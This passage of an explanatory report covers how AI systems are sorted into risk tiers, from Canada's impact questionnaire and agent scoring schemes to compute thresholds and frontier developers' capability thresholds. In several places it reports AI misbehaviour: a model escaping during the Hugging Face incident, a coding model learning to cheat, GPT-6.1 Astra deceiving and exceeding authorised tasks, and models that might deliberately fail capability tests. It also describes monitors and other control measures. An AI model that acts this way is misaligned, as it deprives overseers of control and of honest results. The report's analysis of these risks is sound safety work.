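The drawback of this neutrality is that the list can only contain uses that somebody has thought of. The Act requires an annual review of Annex III, and the Commission can add uses without a new law, but it has to identify them first. An exhaustive list therefore suits products with a fixed use, such as credit scoring, better than a general office agent whose tasks change with each request. A system's tier also doesn't depend on what it can access, so the hotel's booking agent stays in the same tier whether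 or not the account it borrows can open the payroll files.

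## How do questionnaires turn answers into a score?

The EU AI Act sorts systems with a chain of yes-or-no questions, and a single answer can settle the tier. A scoring questionnaire gives points for each answer and combines them into a number that determines the tier. An assessor can then count things that a list of uses leaves out, such as how many other systems a hotel's booking agent connects to. But somebody has to choose the points and the rule for combining them, and a different rule can move a system from the bottom tier to the top even when the answers stay the same.

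### Canada's questionnaire

Canadian federal departments must complete a questionnaire called the Algorithmic Impact Assessment before they start using a system that makes administrative decisions about people, or helps officials make them, such as whether to grant a visa or a benefit. They fill it in when design begins and again before launch, publish the final result, and update it if the system's functions change.

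The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (updated May 2026) describes a questionnaire with 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about mitigation, worth up to 77. The sample questions below paraphrase the Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* (2025).

| Risk area | Questions | Maximum points | Sample question |
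| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Project | 10 | 22 | Is the project under intense public scrutiny? |
| System | 9 | 17 | Is there a manual alternative if the system is down for long? |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Will the algorithm keep learning as people use it? |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Does the decision concern health, employment or policing, for example? |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Can the effects of the decision be reversed? |
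| Data | 16 | 55 | Does the system use personal information? |

The sum of these points is the raw impact score. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports that Treasury Board staff set the points for each question by judging how significant it was relative to the others. The total therefore reflects their opinion of each question's importance and doesn't estimate the probability or size of harm.

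Public Services and Procurement Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (AIA)* is a completed questionnaire for a prototype assistant that summarises pay cases and recommends next steps to the staff clearing a backlog. The assistant scored 54 points on an older version of the questionnaire, at least 25 of them from questions about data. Using several data sources, taking input from a connected device and interfacing with other IT systems added 4 points each. The team also rated the effect on health and well-being as "moderate" because the assistant would spare staff repetitive work and reduce their stress. That answer added 2 points, while "little to no impact" would have added 1, so a benefit to staff raised the risk score.

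The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat tells departments to select the option with the lowest score when they don't know the answer to a question. This is a serious flaw in a screen, because a team that never checked whether its system connects to others can score lower than a team that checked and found that it does. Defaulting to the highest score is safer for screening and gives the team a reason to find out.

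### Four levels and one deduction

The raw score, as a percentage of the maximum, determines which of four levels the project falls into. The requirements here come from the 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, which the government has since amended.

| Level | Score | Staff training | Who approves the system |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
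| I, little to no impact | 0–25% | None | Nobody |
| II, moderate | 26–50% | Documentation | Nobody |
| III, high | 51–75% | Documentation and courses | The deputy head, the department's top official |
| IV, very high | 76–100% | Documentation, recurring courses and proof of completion | The Treasury Board, a committee of ministers |

Under the Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, projects at levels II, III and IV must undergo peer review. Level II requires one qualified expert and level IV requires two, though a department can instead publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. A level II system may make decisions without direct human involvement, but a person must make the final decision at level IV.

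Mitigation can lower the level. If a department gets at least 80% of the mitigation points, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score. Suppose a system has 132 of the 169 risk points, or 78%, which is level IV. Eighty percent of 77 is 61.6, so the department needs 62 mitigation points. With 62, the score drops to 132 × 0.85 = 112.2 points, or 66%, and the system is at level III. With 61 there is no deduction, the system stays at level IV, and ministers have to approve it. (The deduction is 15% of the score, not 15 points. The pay assistant's 54 became 46.)

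The pay assistant also came close to this threshold. It had 37 mitigation points, and an older page from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gives maximums of 46 for mitigation and 126 for risk, which appear to be the ones that applied. On those figures it earned 80.4% of the mitigation points, and with one point fewer it would have lost the deduction. Its level would have stayed the same, because 43% and 37% are both level II.

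The deduction can lower a system by at most one level, and a system with a raw score of 90% stays at level IV whatever its department does. For screening, the boundary between levels I and II matters most, because level I requires no peer review. A system with 48 points (28%) would fall to 24% and no longer need peer review. The deduction applies to the whole score, so good privacy measures can help cancel points that a system got because its decisions are irreversible.

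A bigger drawback of adding up the answers is that low scores in other areas can offset a severe impact. A system whose decisions are irreversible and very harmful could get the maximum on every impact question and no points in the other areas. It would have 52 of 169 points, or 31%, which is level II. Adding the maximum for the type of decision would bring it to 36%, still level II. A real system with impacts that severe would score points elsewhere, but it would need 129 points in total to reach level IV.

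Level II seems to be a common result. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada's *CIMM* (2023) lists seven assessments that the department had published by December 2023. At least four resulted in a level II rating, including the one for a tool that sorts visitor visa applications from abroad.

### ARC: one high score is enough

Liu, Saxena and Asthana (2026), in *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)*, designed a questionnaire for agents that companies build for themselves. The assessor picks one of seven types of agent, such as a coding assistant or a transaction agent, and records how much autonomy the agent has on Feng and colleagues' five levels. Then the assessor scores the agent from 1 (low) to 3 (high) on twelve dimensions:

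- autonomy
- scope of decisions
- temporal coupling (whether one action sets off others)
- authority to act
- reach into other systems
- blast radius (how many people a failure affects)
- persistence of memory
- reversibility
- control over other agents
- sensitivity of data
- aggregation of data
- paths by which data can leave

The type of agent affects which questions apply, but it isn't used to calculate the tier. Any score of 3, or autonomy level 5, puts the agent in the top tier. If the highest score is 2, or the average is at least 1.5, the agent goes in the middle tier. The lowest tier requires a score of 1 on everything.

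The average can't help to separate the low tier from the middle one, although Liu and colleagues say it does. An average of 1.5 requires at least one score of 2 or more, and a single 2 already lifts the agent out of the low tier. A vague clause allows autonomy levels 3 and 4 to move a "borderline" agent up, but otherwise ARC uses the highest score.

Putting a system in the top tier because of a single 3 is still defensible, as the decision-support example shows. The agent gives advice and a person decides, so most of its scores are 1 and its average is 1.42. But it gets a 3 for data sensitivity because some agents of this kind handle clinical or financial records. That puts it in the top tier, where it needs controls such as third-party validation and continuous monitoring.

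This scoring method produces many false alarms. Four of the seven illustrative agents land in the top tier and none in the lowest. Even a tool that only suggests code while a programmer types lands in the middle tier, because it retains information from the session and can access internal code. According to another part of the framework, such tools should be in the lowest tier. If each of twelve dimensions independently had a 10% chance of scoring a 3, 72% of agents would have at least one 3. Real scores tend to rise together, which would lower that figure, but each added dimension raises it.

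A maximum rule also depends heavily on each individual score. The illustrative transaction agent executes purchases and payments, yet it gets a 1 for authority to act, the score for read-only or advisory agents. Under the rubric, "full transaction execution authority" scores a 3, so the agent could well belong in the top tier rather than the middle one, where Liu and colleagues put it. This one doubtful score decides the agent's tier, and they acknowledge that scoring is subjective.

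### A score with a capped term

Narayanan and Nagaraj (2026), in *Recursive Governance*, propose a materiality score for agents in financial institutions:

R = 0.6 × (I × A) + 0.4 × T

*I* is impact, the most harm a wrong output could do, on a scale from 1 to 10. *A* is autonomy, from 1 (a person approves every action) to 5 (nobody reviews individual actions). *T* measures the agent's tools and is the sum of their points, capped at 20. A tool gets 0.5 points if it only reads internal data, 1 if it reads an external source, 2.5 if it makes reversible changes, and 5 if it makes irreversible changes, such as a wire transfer.

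The highest possible *R* is 38. Agents that score at least 28.5 go in Tier 1, the strictest tier. Those that score at least 15.2 but less than 28.5 go in Tier 2, and the rest go in Tier 3. A trading agent with *I* = 10, *A* = 5 and *T* = 13 scores 30 + 5.2 = 35.2, so it goes in Tier 1. The tests that Tier 1 agents must pass include some with hostile instructions hidden in the input. Tier 3 agents only need checks on the distribution of their outputs.

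The tool score is capped because a plain sum can rank a harmless agent very high. Narayanan and Nagaraj give the example of an indexer with 60 read-only tools, an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 1. Adding *I* × *A* to the uncapped tool score gives 2 + 30 = 32. With the cap and the weights, the indexer scores 1.2 + 8 = 9.2 and stays in Tier 3. They prove that the number of tools alone can never lift an agent out of Tier 3, since the tool term adds at most 8 points.

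This fixes the problem with the indexer, but the cap also hides real differences. Forty tools that read internal data and four that move money irreversibly both score 20.

Multiplying impact by autonomy causes more trouble. Consider an agent that can make irreversible payments and has an autonomy score of 3 because somebody reviews its log once a day. Even with the maximum impact and tool scores, it gets 18 + 8 = 26, which is too low for Tier 1. Yet it could send money to the wrong accounts all day before anyone reads the log. An agent that needs approval for every action can score at most 14, so it is always in Tier 3. That is reasonable only if the person approving reads the requests.

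The two 2026 schemes can rate the hotel chain's purchasing agent very differently. The agent pays suppliers without asking, so a strict reader of ARC would give it a 3 for authority to act and put it in the top tier. For the materiality score, suppose it has an impact of 3, an autonomy of 4, two tools that read suppliers' prices and one that pays. *T* is then 7 and *R* is 7.2 + 2.8 = 10, which is in the lowest tier. Raising the impact to 5 would increase *R* to 14.8, which is still in the lowest tier.

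### Sum, product, maximum and veto

Imagine three systems, each with scores from 1 to 5 on twelve questions. (This is a wider scale than ARC's.)

| | Eleven 1s and one 5 | Seven 1s and five 2s | Twelve 3s |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sum | 16 | 17 | 36 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1.42 | 3.00 |
| Product | 5 | 32 | 531,441 |
| Maximum | 5 | 2 | 3 |

A system with one 5 and eleven 1s averages 1.33 out of 5, which suggests low risk. The sum and the product also rank it last for risk, below a system with nothing worse than a 2. A maximum rule puts it in the top tier. If the 5 stands for unrestricted access to customers' savings, the maximum is clearly right, because eleven reassuring answers about other things don't make the savings any safer.

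The maximum is also flawed, because it ignores how many problems a system has. It gives the same result for one 3 as for twelve, and it ranks twelve 3s below one 5. The system with moderate problems everywhere may be the worse of those two, since one weakness can make another easier to exploit.

Adding scores makes sense when the risks themselves add up, as with the total loss from several small errors. Multiplying them makes sense when harm requires every factor at once. For example, an agent that can't reach any payment system won't steal money however badly it behaves, so a zero for access should make the whole score zero. But the numbers on Canada's impact scale and the scales in the 2026 schemes only rank the answers. An autonomy score of 4 doesn't mean twice as much autonomy as a score of 2, yet adding or multiplying the scores treats them as amounts.

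With a veto, selected answers can set the tier by themselves, while the others still go into a total. The AI Act's profiling rule works this way because it overrides every exemption. A maximum rule lets any question set the tier, whereas a designer can reserve vetoes for answers that would justify a full review on their own. A sum with a few vetoes seems the best of these options for screening, because a severe answer isn't lost in the total and a system isn't sent to review just because it retains memory of a session. The designer still has to know which answers should trigger a veto.

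### Cox's objection to risk matrices

A risk matrix is a grid with likelihood along one side, severity along the other, and a rating in each cell. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008), Louis Anthony Cox showed that a matrix can rate a smaller risk above a larger one, where risk is measured as probability times loss. If frequent hazards tend to be mild and rare ones severe, the ratings can be worse than random.

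For example, a matrix might divide probability and loss into two bands each, at 50% and $50,000. A hazard that is low on both is rated "low", and a hazard that is high on only one is rated "medium".

| Probability | Loss | Rating | Probability × loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 40% | $35,000 | Low | $14,000 |
| 70% | $5,000 | Medium | $3,500 |
| 10% | $65,000 | Medium | $6,500 |

The hazard with the lowest rating has the largest expected loss. A manager who used the ratings to compare it with each of the other two would be wrong both times, and would do better on average by tossing a coin. The bands cause the error, because the lowest-rated hazard is near the top of the low band on both scales, while the others are high on one scale but very low on the other.

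The product *I* × *A* in the materiality score is a matrix of this kind, with autonomy in place of likelihood. Cox's bad case, where high values of one input go with low values of the other, is likely here because a sensible company gives its most dangerous agents the least autonomy. An agent with an impact of 10 and an autonomy of 1 gets the same product as one with an impact of 2 and an autonomy of 5. Narayanan and Nagaraj try out their score on 17 invented agents whose impact and autonomy mostly rise together, which is the easy case for a matrix.

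A screen only has to put each system on the right side of a cut-off. Scoring two systems in the wrong order therefore does little harm if both get a full review. But such scores can also put systems on the wrong side of the cut-off. If "medium" triggered a review in the example above, the screen would flag the two smaller risks and miss the largest.

### No test against later incidents

Neither Canada's guidance nor the two 2026 papers compare scores with what the systems later did. Liu and colleagues' scores illustrate typical agents. Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation checks that the formula and the software around it behave as designed, but its agents are invented, so it can't show whether a high score precedes real trouble. Canada has used its questionnaire since 2019 and revised the points several times, so it has the best chance of building up a record of scores and outcomes. Kaye counted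 22 published assessments in August 2024. If 4% of those systems were bad, as in the earlier example with 500, about one of the 22 would be bad, which is far too few to show whether the levels predict trouble.

A designer could get some evidence sooner by testing the questionnaire on agents from known incidents and similar agents that have run without trouble. People who don't know which agents are which would score them all, using only the information available before launch. If the agents from the incidents didn't score higher than the others, the points or the rule for combining them would need to change.

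## How do developers of the largest models decide which ones need more testing?

The hotel chain rents the model that runs its booking agent from a developer such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind. Before release, the developer screens the model alone to check whether it could contribute to a catastrophe in somebody's hands. The chain, by contrast, has to worry about what one agent might do with guest records and a mail tool.

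Laws pick out these models mainly by how much computing went into training them. Developers rely more on tests of what the finished model can do.

### Counting training operations

A compute threshold is a number of training operations above which a law presumes that a model needs extra scrutiny. An operation is one step of arithmetic, such as multiplying two numbers. For a language model, a common rule of thumb is

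operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens,

where the parameters are the model's weights and the tokens are those in its training text. A model with 70 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens takes about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations. With 300 billion parameters and the same text, the total is 2.7 × 10²⁵. Reaching 10²⁶ would take about 1.1 trillion parameters.

| Law | Threshold | Revenue test | Main duties |
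| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | None | Test the model, including with adversarial methods, and reduce systemic risks |
| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year for the heaviest duties | Publish a safety framework and follow it, and report serious incidents |
| New York's RAISE Act, as amended | 10²⁶ | Over $500 million a year | Similar to California's, from January 2027 |

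The 300-billion-parameter model would be over the European line and under both American ones.

Lawmakers chose these numbers when few or no models exceeded them. In 2023, only a handful of models, such as GPT-4, were thought to have used more than 10²⁵ operations in training. The higher figure comes from President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which set it above the computation used for any model known at the time. The aim was to cover the next generation of models and exempt universities and start-ups. The revenue test also protects companies that earn less than $500 million. That makes sense for paperwork, but a developer's low revenue doesn't make its model behave any better.

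### What the count misses

In December 2026, Anthropic disclosed that most of the Claude models it released that year, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train (Kaplan, 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). According to a post in *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), Anthropic clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training. California's law also counts those stages, so the figure can be compared with the law's threshold. A reply to the post points out that the largest models, such as Mythos and Fable, could still be above the threshold, because Anthropic said only "most".

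Anthropic is therefore probably still a frontier developer under SB 53, because one model above the threshold is enough to qualify. But the duty to publish a report on each new frontier model would not apply to its models below the threshold.

The Chinese news outlet IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic founder, also said a 10²⁶ FLOP threshold by itself could miss capable models, and that relying on it had left the Hugging Face incident outside the rules. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish believes that Anthropic trains more efficiently than its rivals, so the lower threshold would cover more of its own models than of most competitors'. That makes the recommendation easier to trust than a typical company's advice on regulation.

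A lower threshold would not stay adequate for long. If training methods became three times as efficient each year, a rate that Anthropic uses as an illustration in its own policy, a model that takes 10²⁶ operations to train today would take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. A threshold cut tenfold would therefore last about two years.

The count also leaves out the computing a model uses after training, even though many recent models get better answers by reasoning at length before they reply. And a large total doesn't guarantee an unusually capable model. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* notes that Grok 4 trained on more data than any earlier model, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than GPT-5 or Claude Opus 4.

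For alignment, the larger gap is that the number of operations doesn't measure propensity. The law would treat two developers' models alike if both used the same number of operations in training, even if one was trained on carefully checked exercises and the other on exercises that reward cheating.

### Why keep it as a first filter?

Unlike test results, a developer's estimate of training compute is available before the model exists, so a regulator can arrange scrutiny in time for the training run. The figure is also easy to calculate, and outsiders can roughly check it against the company's chips and electricity use. McCandlish himself still considers compute an important foundation for AI development.

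False alarms from a first filter are also acceptable if the next step takes little effort. Under the EU AI Act, the threshold only creates a presumption, which a provider can contest by arguing that its model doesn't pose systemic risks. But a first filter shouldn't miss models that need more testing, so compute works best as one of several triggers, any of which is enough. The EU comes close to this because the European Commission can designate a model below 10²⁵ on other grounds, such as its capabilities or its number of users. California has no such power. Its Department of Technology can recommend a new definition, but legislators have to adopt it.

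Another candidate is pretraining loss, a measure of how poorly a model predicts text before it goes through reinforcement learning. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed in November 2026 that each developer adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements. A developer would not cross a limit until it had become good enough at understanding and monitoring its models. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, so it should catch some efficient models that an operation count misses. Kaplan welcomes the idea of shared measures but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on loss. Because pretraining loss is measured before reinforcement learning, it does not reflect what happens in that stage, when the coding model in the earlier example learned to cheat.

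### Anthropic's thresholds for sabotage and automated research

A capability threshold specifies something a model might be able to do and the safeguards it would then need. According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, company frameworks that set such thresholds served as a foundation for SB 53, the RAISE Act and the EU AI Act.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons and two that bear on alignment. One of the alignment thresholds covers misaligned AI systems in high-stakes settings. For a system to cross it, people must rely on the system heavily, and it must have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity for autonomous action and subterfuge. Together, these conditions must make it plausible that the system could commit sabotage that substantially and irreversibly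 raises the odds of a later global catastrophe.

Reliance and access depend on how people use a model, so the same model could cross this threshold in one organisation but not another. Anthropic expects the threshold to apply first inside AI companies, where a model might tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. Anthropic responds by describing the model's capabilities, propensities and monitoring in a Risk Report, published every three to six months. It also recommends that any developer in this position make a strong argument that its systems will not carry out such sabotage.

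The other threshold covers AI that automates research and development. There are two ways to cross it:

- Anthropic's models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost.
- Progress in AI capabilities runs at double the rate that Anthropic would expect without much help from AI, and automation is a plausible reason.

Doubling the rate of progress means making two years' progress in one. If better methods and more computing power normally multiply a model's effective scale by 9 in a year, doubling the rate would multiply it by 81.

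The policy doesn't specify the tests in advance. *Anthropic Risk Report*, by thezvi, gives some scores from the August 2026 report for how well models could substitute for the company's researchers. Mythos 5 scored 50.3%, Mythos Preview 54.8%, and an unreleased model 62.8%. Outsiders can check only part of such evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* notes that the February report relied substantially on internal tests and monitoring that the public can't see.

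METR looked at the question again in October with a high level of access. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports METR's finding that Anthropic was developing AI about twice as fast as a year earlier. This finding can't be compared directly with the second route, because Anthropic's policy measures progress against a period in which AI contributed little to research, and because faster development work need not raise capabilities at the same rate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) adds that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that researchers at both organisations were significantly uncertain how to interpret what they saw.

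The July revision made it harder to meet the threshold by the second route. The threshold is not met if AI does much of the research but only offsets a slowdown from other causes. This follows from Anthropic's aim of detecting the start of runaway self-improvement. The rule would be a poor trigger for alignment scrutiny by itself. A model that writes most of a company's research code has the same opportunities for sabotage whether or not progress is speeding up, so the sabotage threshold has to cover cases where it isn't.

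Crossing the research threshold would commit Anthropic to an outside review of any Risk Report with significant redactions. At this stage, it also plans to log all critical development work and use AI to search the logs for suspicious behaviour by people or models. However, it would not necessarily pause development. GovAI notes that the first version of the policy promised a pause if adequate safeguards weren't ready. Since February 2026, Anthropic has committed to delay only in certain circumstances, such as when it has a clear lead over its competitors. It thinks that if one careful developer paused, the least careful could set the pace. This argument is reasonable, but the change means that crossing the threshold now leads more reliably to a report than to a pause.

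Anthropic (2026) concluded in February that Claude Opus 4.6 was below an earlier version of the research threshold, but said that ruling the threshold out was becoming harder and took more subjective judgement than it would like. The company had therefore promised a sabotage report for every future frontier model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, regardless of the threshold test's result. When developers can no longer use a screen to confidently rule out the need for a full review, the right response is to give every system that review.

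### OpenAI's self-improvement threshold, and a miss

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework tracks biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement, each with a High and a Critical level. For self-improvement, a model is High if it helps OpenAI's researchers as much as giving each of them a good mid-career research engineer would have in 2024. It is Critical if it can fully automate AI research. One sign would be models improving by a generation in a fifth of the time that took in 2024, and keeping up that pace for several months.

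OpenAI tests for these levels in two steps. It runs automated tests first, then experts do slower "deep dives" where the results warrant them. An internal safety group then advises the company's leaders. A model at High needs sufficient safeguards before release, and a model at Critical also needs them during development. OpenAI studies long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards only as "research categories", without setting levels that trigger any action.

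Astra was the first model to reach Critical, which it did in cybersecurity. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, from September 2026, explains that the model can find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems without a person guiding each step. This is a threshold for misuse, but it matters for alignment because such a model could also break out of the machines meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the company's stronger safeguards to the early evidence about Astra and the Hugging Face break-in.

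*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI was not running its monitoring on the model that escaped because the company had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI now requires new monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as its Sol model. The monitors follow a model's internal activity at every token and should raise an alert within 30 minutes. They add about 20% to the computing bill.

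OpenAI also announced in August that it was rewriting the framework, most of which Constantin dates to 2023. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* indicates one direction by arguing that developers should have structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run. That moves the checkpoint earlier, from release to training, where some of the agents' activity in the Hugging Face incident began.

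### Google DeepMind's threshold for reasoning in secret

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework comes closest to a threshold for hidden goals. Its September 2025 version includes levels for "instrumental reasoning", which combines situational awareness (working out relevant facts about one's own deployment) and stealth (getting around oversight). A model reaches the first level when it has enough of both that, without added safeguards, DeepMind can't rule out the model seriously undermining human control. It reaches the second when DeepMind can't rule this out even if monitors read the model's written reasoning.

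DeepMind researchers have published 5 tests of stealth and 11 of situational awareness. These measure ability. The reasoning is that a model that can't deceive its overseers can't do much with a secret goal, if it has one. This holds as long as models don't fail the tests on purpose, but some can recognise a test. Like tests of self-replication, these tests also can't clear a model that passes, and most capable models will eventually pass, including ones with no secret goal.

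For the first level, DeepMind proposes an automated monitor that reads the model's reasoning. It treats safeguards for the second level as a matter for research, which leaves the more dangerous level without a settled response. The framework has separate levels for accelerating and automating AI research. A model that reaches these levels needs tighter security, and a safety case before release or large-scale internal use.

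### Loss of control in the EU's Code of Practice

The EU AI Act requires providers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce that risk, but leaves the details to a voluntary Code of Practice. Emmerson, Nguyen-Le and colleagues (2026), in *An Open Pipeline and Dashboard for Systemic-Risk Evidence*, list the four risks that the Code prioritises: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyber offence; harmful manipulation; and loss of control, meaning that people can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down a model.

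A company that signs the Code has to assess the risk of loss of control for every model in this class. No capability test comes first, so a model's legal classification, usually based on the compute threshold, determines whether it is assessed. The Code divides the sources of risk into capabilities, propensities and affordances, much as a screen for deployed systems would. Capabilities include long-term planning and evading oversight. Propensities include tendencies to resist changes to its goals, seek power or collude with other AI systems. Affordances include access to tools and computing power, and the amount of human oversight. Of the schemes in this section, the Code separates these three most clearly. However, the model's provider has to assess all three, and it can only guess at the conditions in which its customers will use the model.

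Emmerson and colleagues tried to turn the four risks into public scores. They ran 18 models on 1,188 items from 19 existing benchmarks. They reworded each item and placed it in a simulated workplace with some pressure to misbehave. When they scored each item by a model's worst response instead of its average, scores fell by 14 to 37 points. A pass mark based on averages would hide those failures, just as a questionnaire's total can hide one severe answer.

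Their dashboard also lets users choose how much capability affects the score. The score is *s*^(1−*w*) × (100 − *c*)^*w*, where *s* is measured safety, *c* is general capability and *w* is the weight on capability. A model with a safety score of 80 and a capability of 60 scores 80 if *w* is 0 and about 57 if *w* is 0.5. The first score describes how the model tends to behave, and the second also accounts for how much it could do if it behaved badly, so neither is the single correct score. Emmerson and colleagues caution that their scores do not measure legal compliance.

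### A release that alignment tests stopped

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. OpenAI's safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model had fallen short of the company's standards in alignment tests, Reuters reported. The *Wall Street Journal*, cited by Reuters, reported that the model deceived more and had trouble staying within its authorised tasks.

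Neither kind of threshold would have singled this model out, because a well-behaved model with the same capabilities and training compute would have landed in the same tier under all the laws and frameworks above. A measurement of propensity stopped the release, and the model was going to get a full examination anyway. OpenAI released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

The case is good evidence that alignment tests can override a commercial plan, but weaker evidence about how strict the standard is, because OpenAI set the standard, ran the tests and made the decision. A company that cancels a release may still use the model internally. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* treats internal use, with alignment tests and close monitoring, as a separate stage between sandboxed research and public release.

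### What the hotel chain can inherit

Unfavorable findings about a model apply to systems built on it more reliably than favorable ones do. If a developer reports that a model sometimes deceives its users, the hotel chain should assume that its booking agent might do so too. But a finding that the model is below every threshold means only that it probably can't help cause a catastrophe. The agent could still email the payroll files to a stranger, because doing so requires none of the capabilities these thresholds measure.

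The developer's results on capability carry over best to the chain's system, as long as the chain uses the version that the developer tested and doesn't train it further. Even then, new tools can let the system do more than the model could in the tests. Results on propensity carry over less well because propensity depends on the instructions and software around the model, as OpenAI found after the Hugging Face incident. Nothing about affordances carries over, because no developer knows details such as the agent logging in through a manager's account.

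Safeguards carry over only if they are part of the service the chain buys. For example, OpenAI has applied its new monitoring to all use of Astra with tools since 7 August. A company that runs a downloaded model on its own servers gets no such monitoring unless it builds its own.

Often a third company buys access to the model, builds the agent and sells it to the hotel chain. Gardhouse and colleagues argue that agents widen existing information gaps between model providers, system providers and the organisations that deploy the result. The chain can narrow the gap by asking its supplier which version of which model the agent uses, where the developer's test results are, and what the supplier has changed since those tests. It should also ask for notice before the supplier switches models, because the chain's answer about unintended behaviour may no longer hold, even if the agent keeps the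 same accounts and tools.

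## Do different people give the same system the same tier?

A hotel chain and the supplier of its AI booking agent could both fill in the same screening form honestly and still put the agent in different tiers. They may know different things about the agent, or interpret a term such as "preparatory task" differently. Whether the agent gets a full review would then depend on who filled in the form.

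### Agreement corrected for chance

Suppose two assessors, Ana and Ben, classify the same 100 systems. Each marks 20 as high-risk, but only 10 systems are on both lists.

| | Ben: high-risk | Ben: not high-risk |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ana: high-risk | 10 | 10 |
| Ana: not high-risk | 10 | 70 |

Ana and Ben agree on 80 of the 100 systems, a raw agreement of 80%. Much of that comes from both of them clearing most systems. If Ben had picked his 20 at random, he would still have agreed with Ana on 68% of the systems on average, matching 4 of her 20 picks and 64 of the 80 she cleared.

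Cohen's kappa measures how far two assessors get from chance agreement towards perfect agreement:

κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.80 − 0.68) / (1 − 0.68) ≈ 0.38

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. If Ana is right about all 20 systems she rated high-risk, Ben misses half of them, so his sensitivity is 50%, the same as that of the worse screen in the first worked example.

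Raw agreement is even more misleading when high-risk systems are rare. If Ana and Ben each marked 5 systems as high-risk and had none in common, they would still agree on 90 of 100, with a kappa of −0.05. But kappa also depends on the mix of systems, so comparing kappas from different studies is risky. Disagreeing on 20 systems gives a kappa of 0.38 in the earlier example, but would give 0.60 if each assessor had marked half of the 100 as high-risk.

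Cohen's kappa works only for two fixed assessors, and *Measurement Without Validity* (2026) warns that using it for larger groups gives an invalid result. Fleiss' kappa works for more than two, and Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing ratings. Both have roughly the same scale.

### Practitioners who classified their own systems

Schnitzer and colleagues had 78 employees of one industrial company use a web tool that turns the AI Act's classification rules into questions. The participants applied it to AI systems from their own work. Researchers watched 11 participants, and the other 67 worked alone.

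Ten of the 11 answered a follow-up questionnaire, and only half of them agreed that they felt confident using the tool by themselves, even though the researchers had sometimes explained a question when asked. In the second group, 21 of 67 had trouble with particular questions. Nine people named the question about whether other EU product law covers the system and requires an outside check. Answering it can require knowing the scope and procedures of 20 separate pieces of legislation.

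When the tool asked whether a system was intended for a banned practice, several people thought about how somebody might misuse it, and often classified it wrongly as a result. An alignment screen needs people to think about both what a system is for and what it could do, so a form that asks about both should probably keep those questions well apart.

The 46 people who reported no trouble may not have answered correctly either. For example, the AI Act and the EU's machinery law define "safety component" differently, so an engineer who knows the machinery definition can misclassify a system without noticing.

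The study is good evidence of where people get stuck, but it did not measure agreement, because no two people classified the same system. It found some misclassifications but did not report how often participants were right, so readers can't calculate an error rate. The researchers collected the data before the European Commission issued its draft guidelines on high-risk systems, and those guidelines may have removed some of the participants' doubts.

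### When several people classify the same system

In its 2023 study *Risk Classification of AI Systems from a Practical Perspective*, the German initiative appliedAI assessed 106 company systems against drafts of the Act. It put 18% in the high-risk tier and 42% in the low-risk tier, and could not classify the other 40%, so the high-risk share could have been anywhere from 18% to 58%. The unclear cases included systems for critical infrastructure, employment and law enforcement.

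appliedAI Institute's *Risk Classification Database*, which includes these systems, notes that the results were unclear partly because the system descriptions lacked details, and that the analysis did not consider the exemptions now in Article 6(3). Still, assessors who must choose a tier for every system would have to guess in cases like these, and they would not all guess the same way.

In *ExploreGen*, Herdel, Šćepanović and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 generate 138 uses of facial recognition and assign each one a tier. Three compliance experts then checked each use. At least two of the three agreed with the model on 94.5% of uses, but agreement among the experts was only moderate, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.49. They had also seen the model's answer and reasoning before giving their own answers, which would normally bring those answers closer together, so experts working independently might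 have agreed even less.

One of the uses was identifying suspects in video footage for the police. GPT-4 rated it high-risk rather than prohibited because the ban applied to real-time identification. Two people wanted to prohibit it because it could violate privacy, while another put it in the lowest tier because the police need it. All three people gave reasons about whether the use is a good idea, but the Act doesn't assign tiers on that basis.

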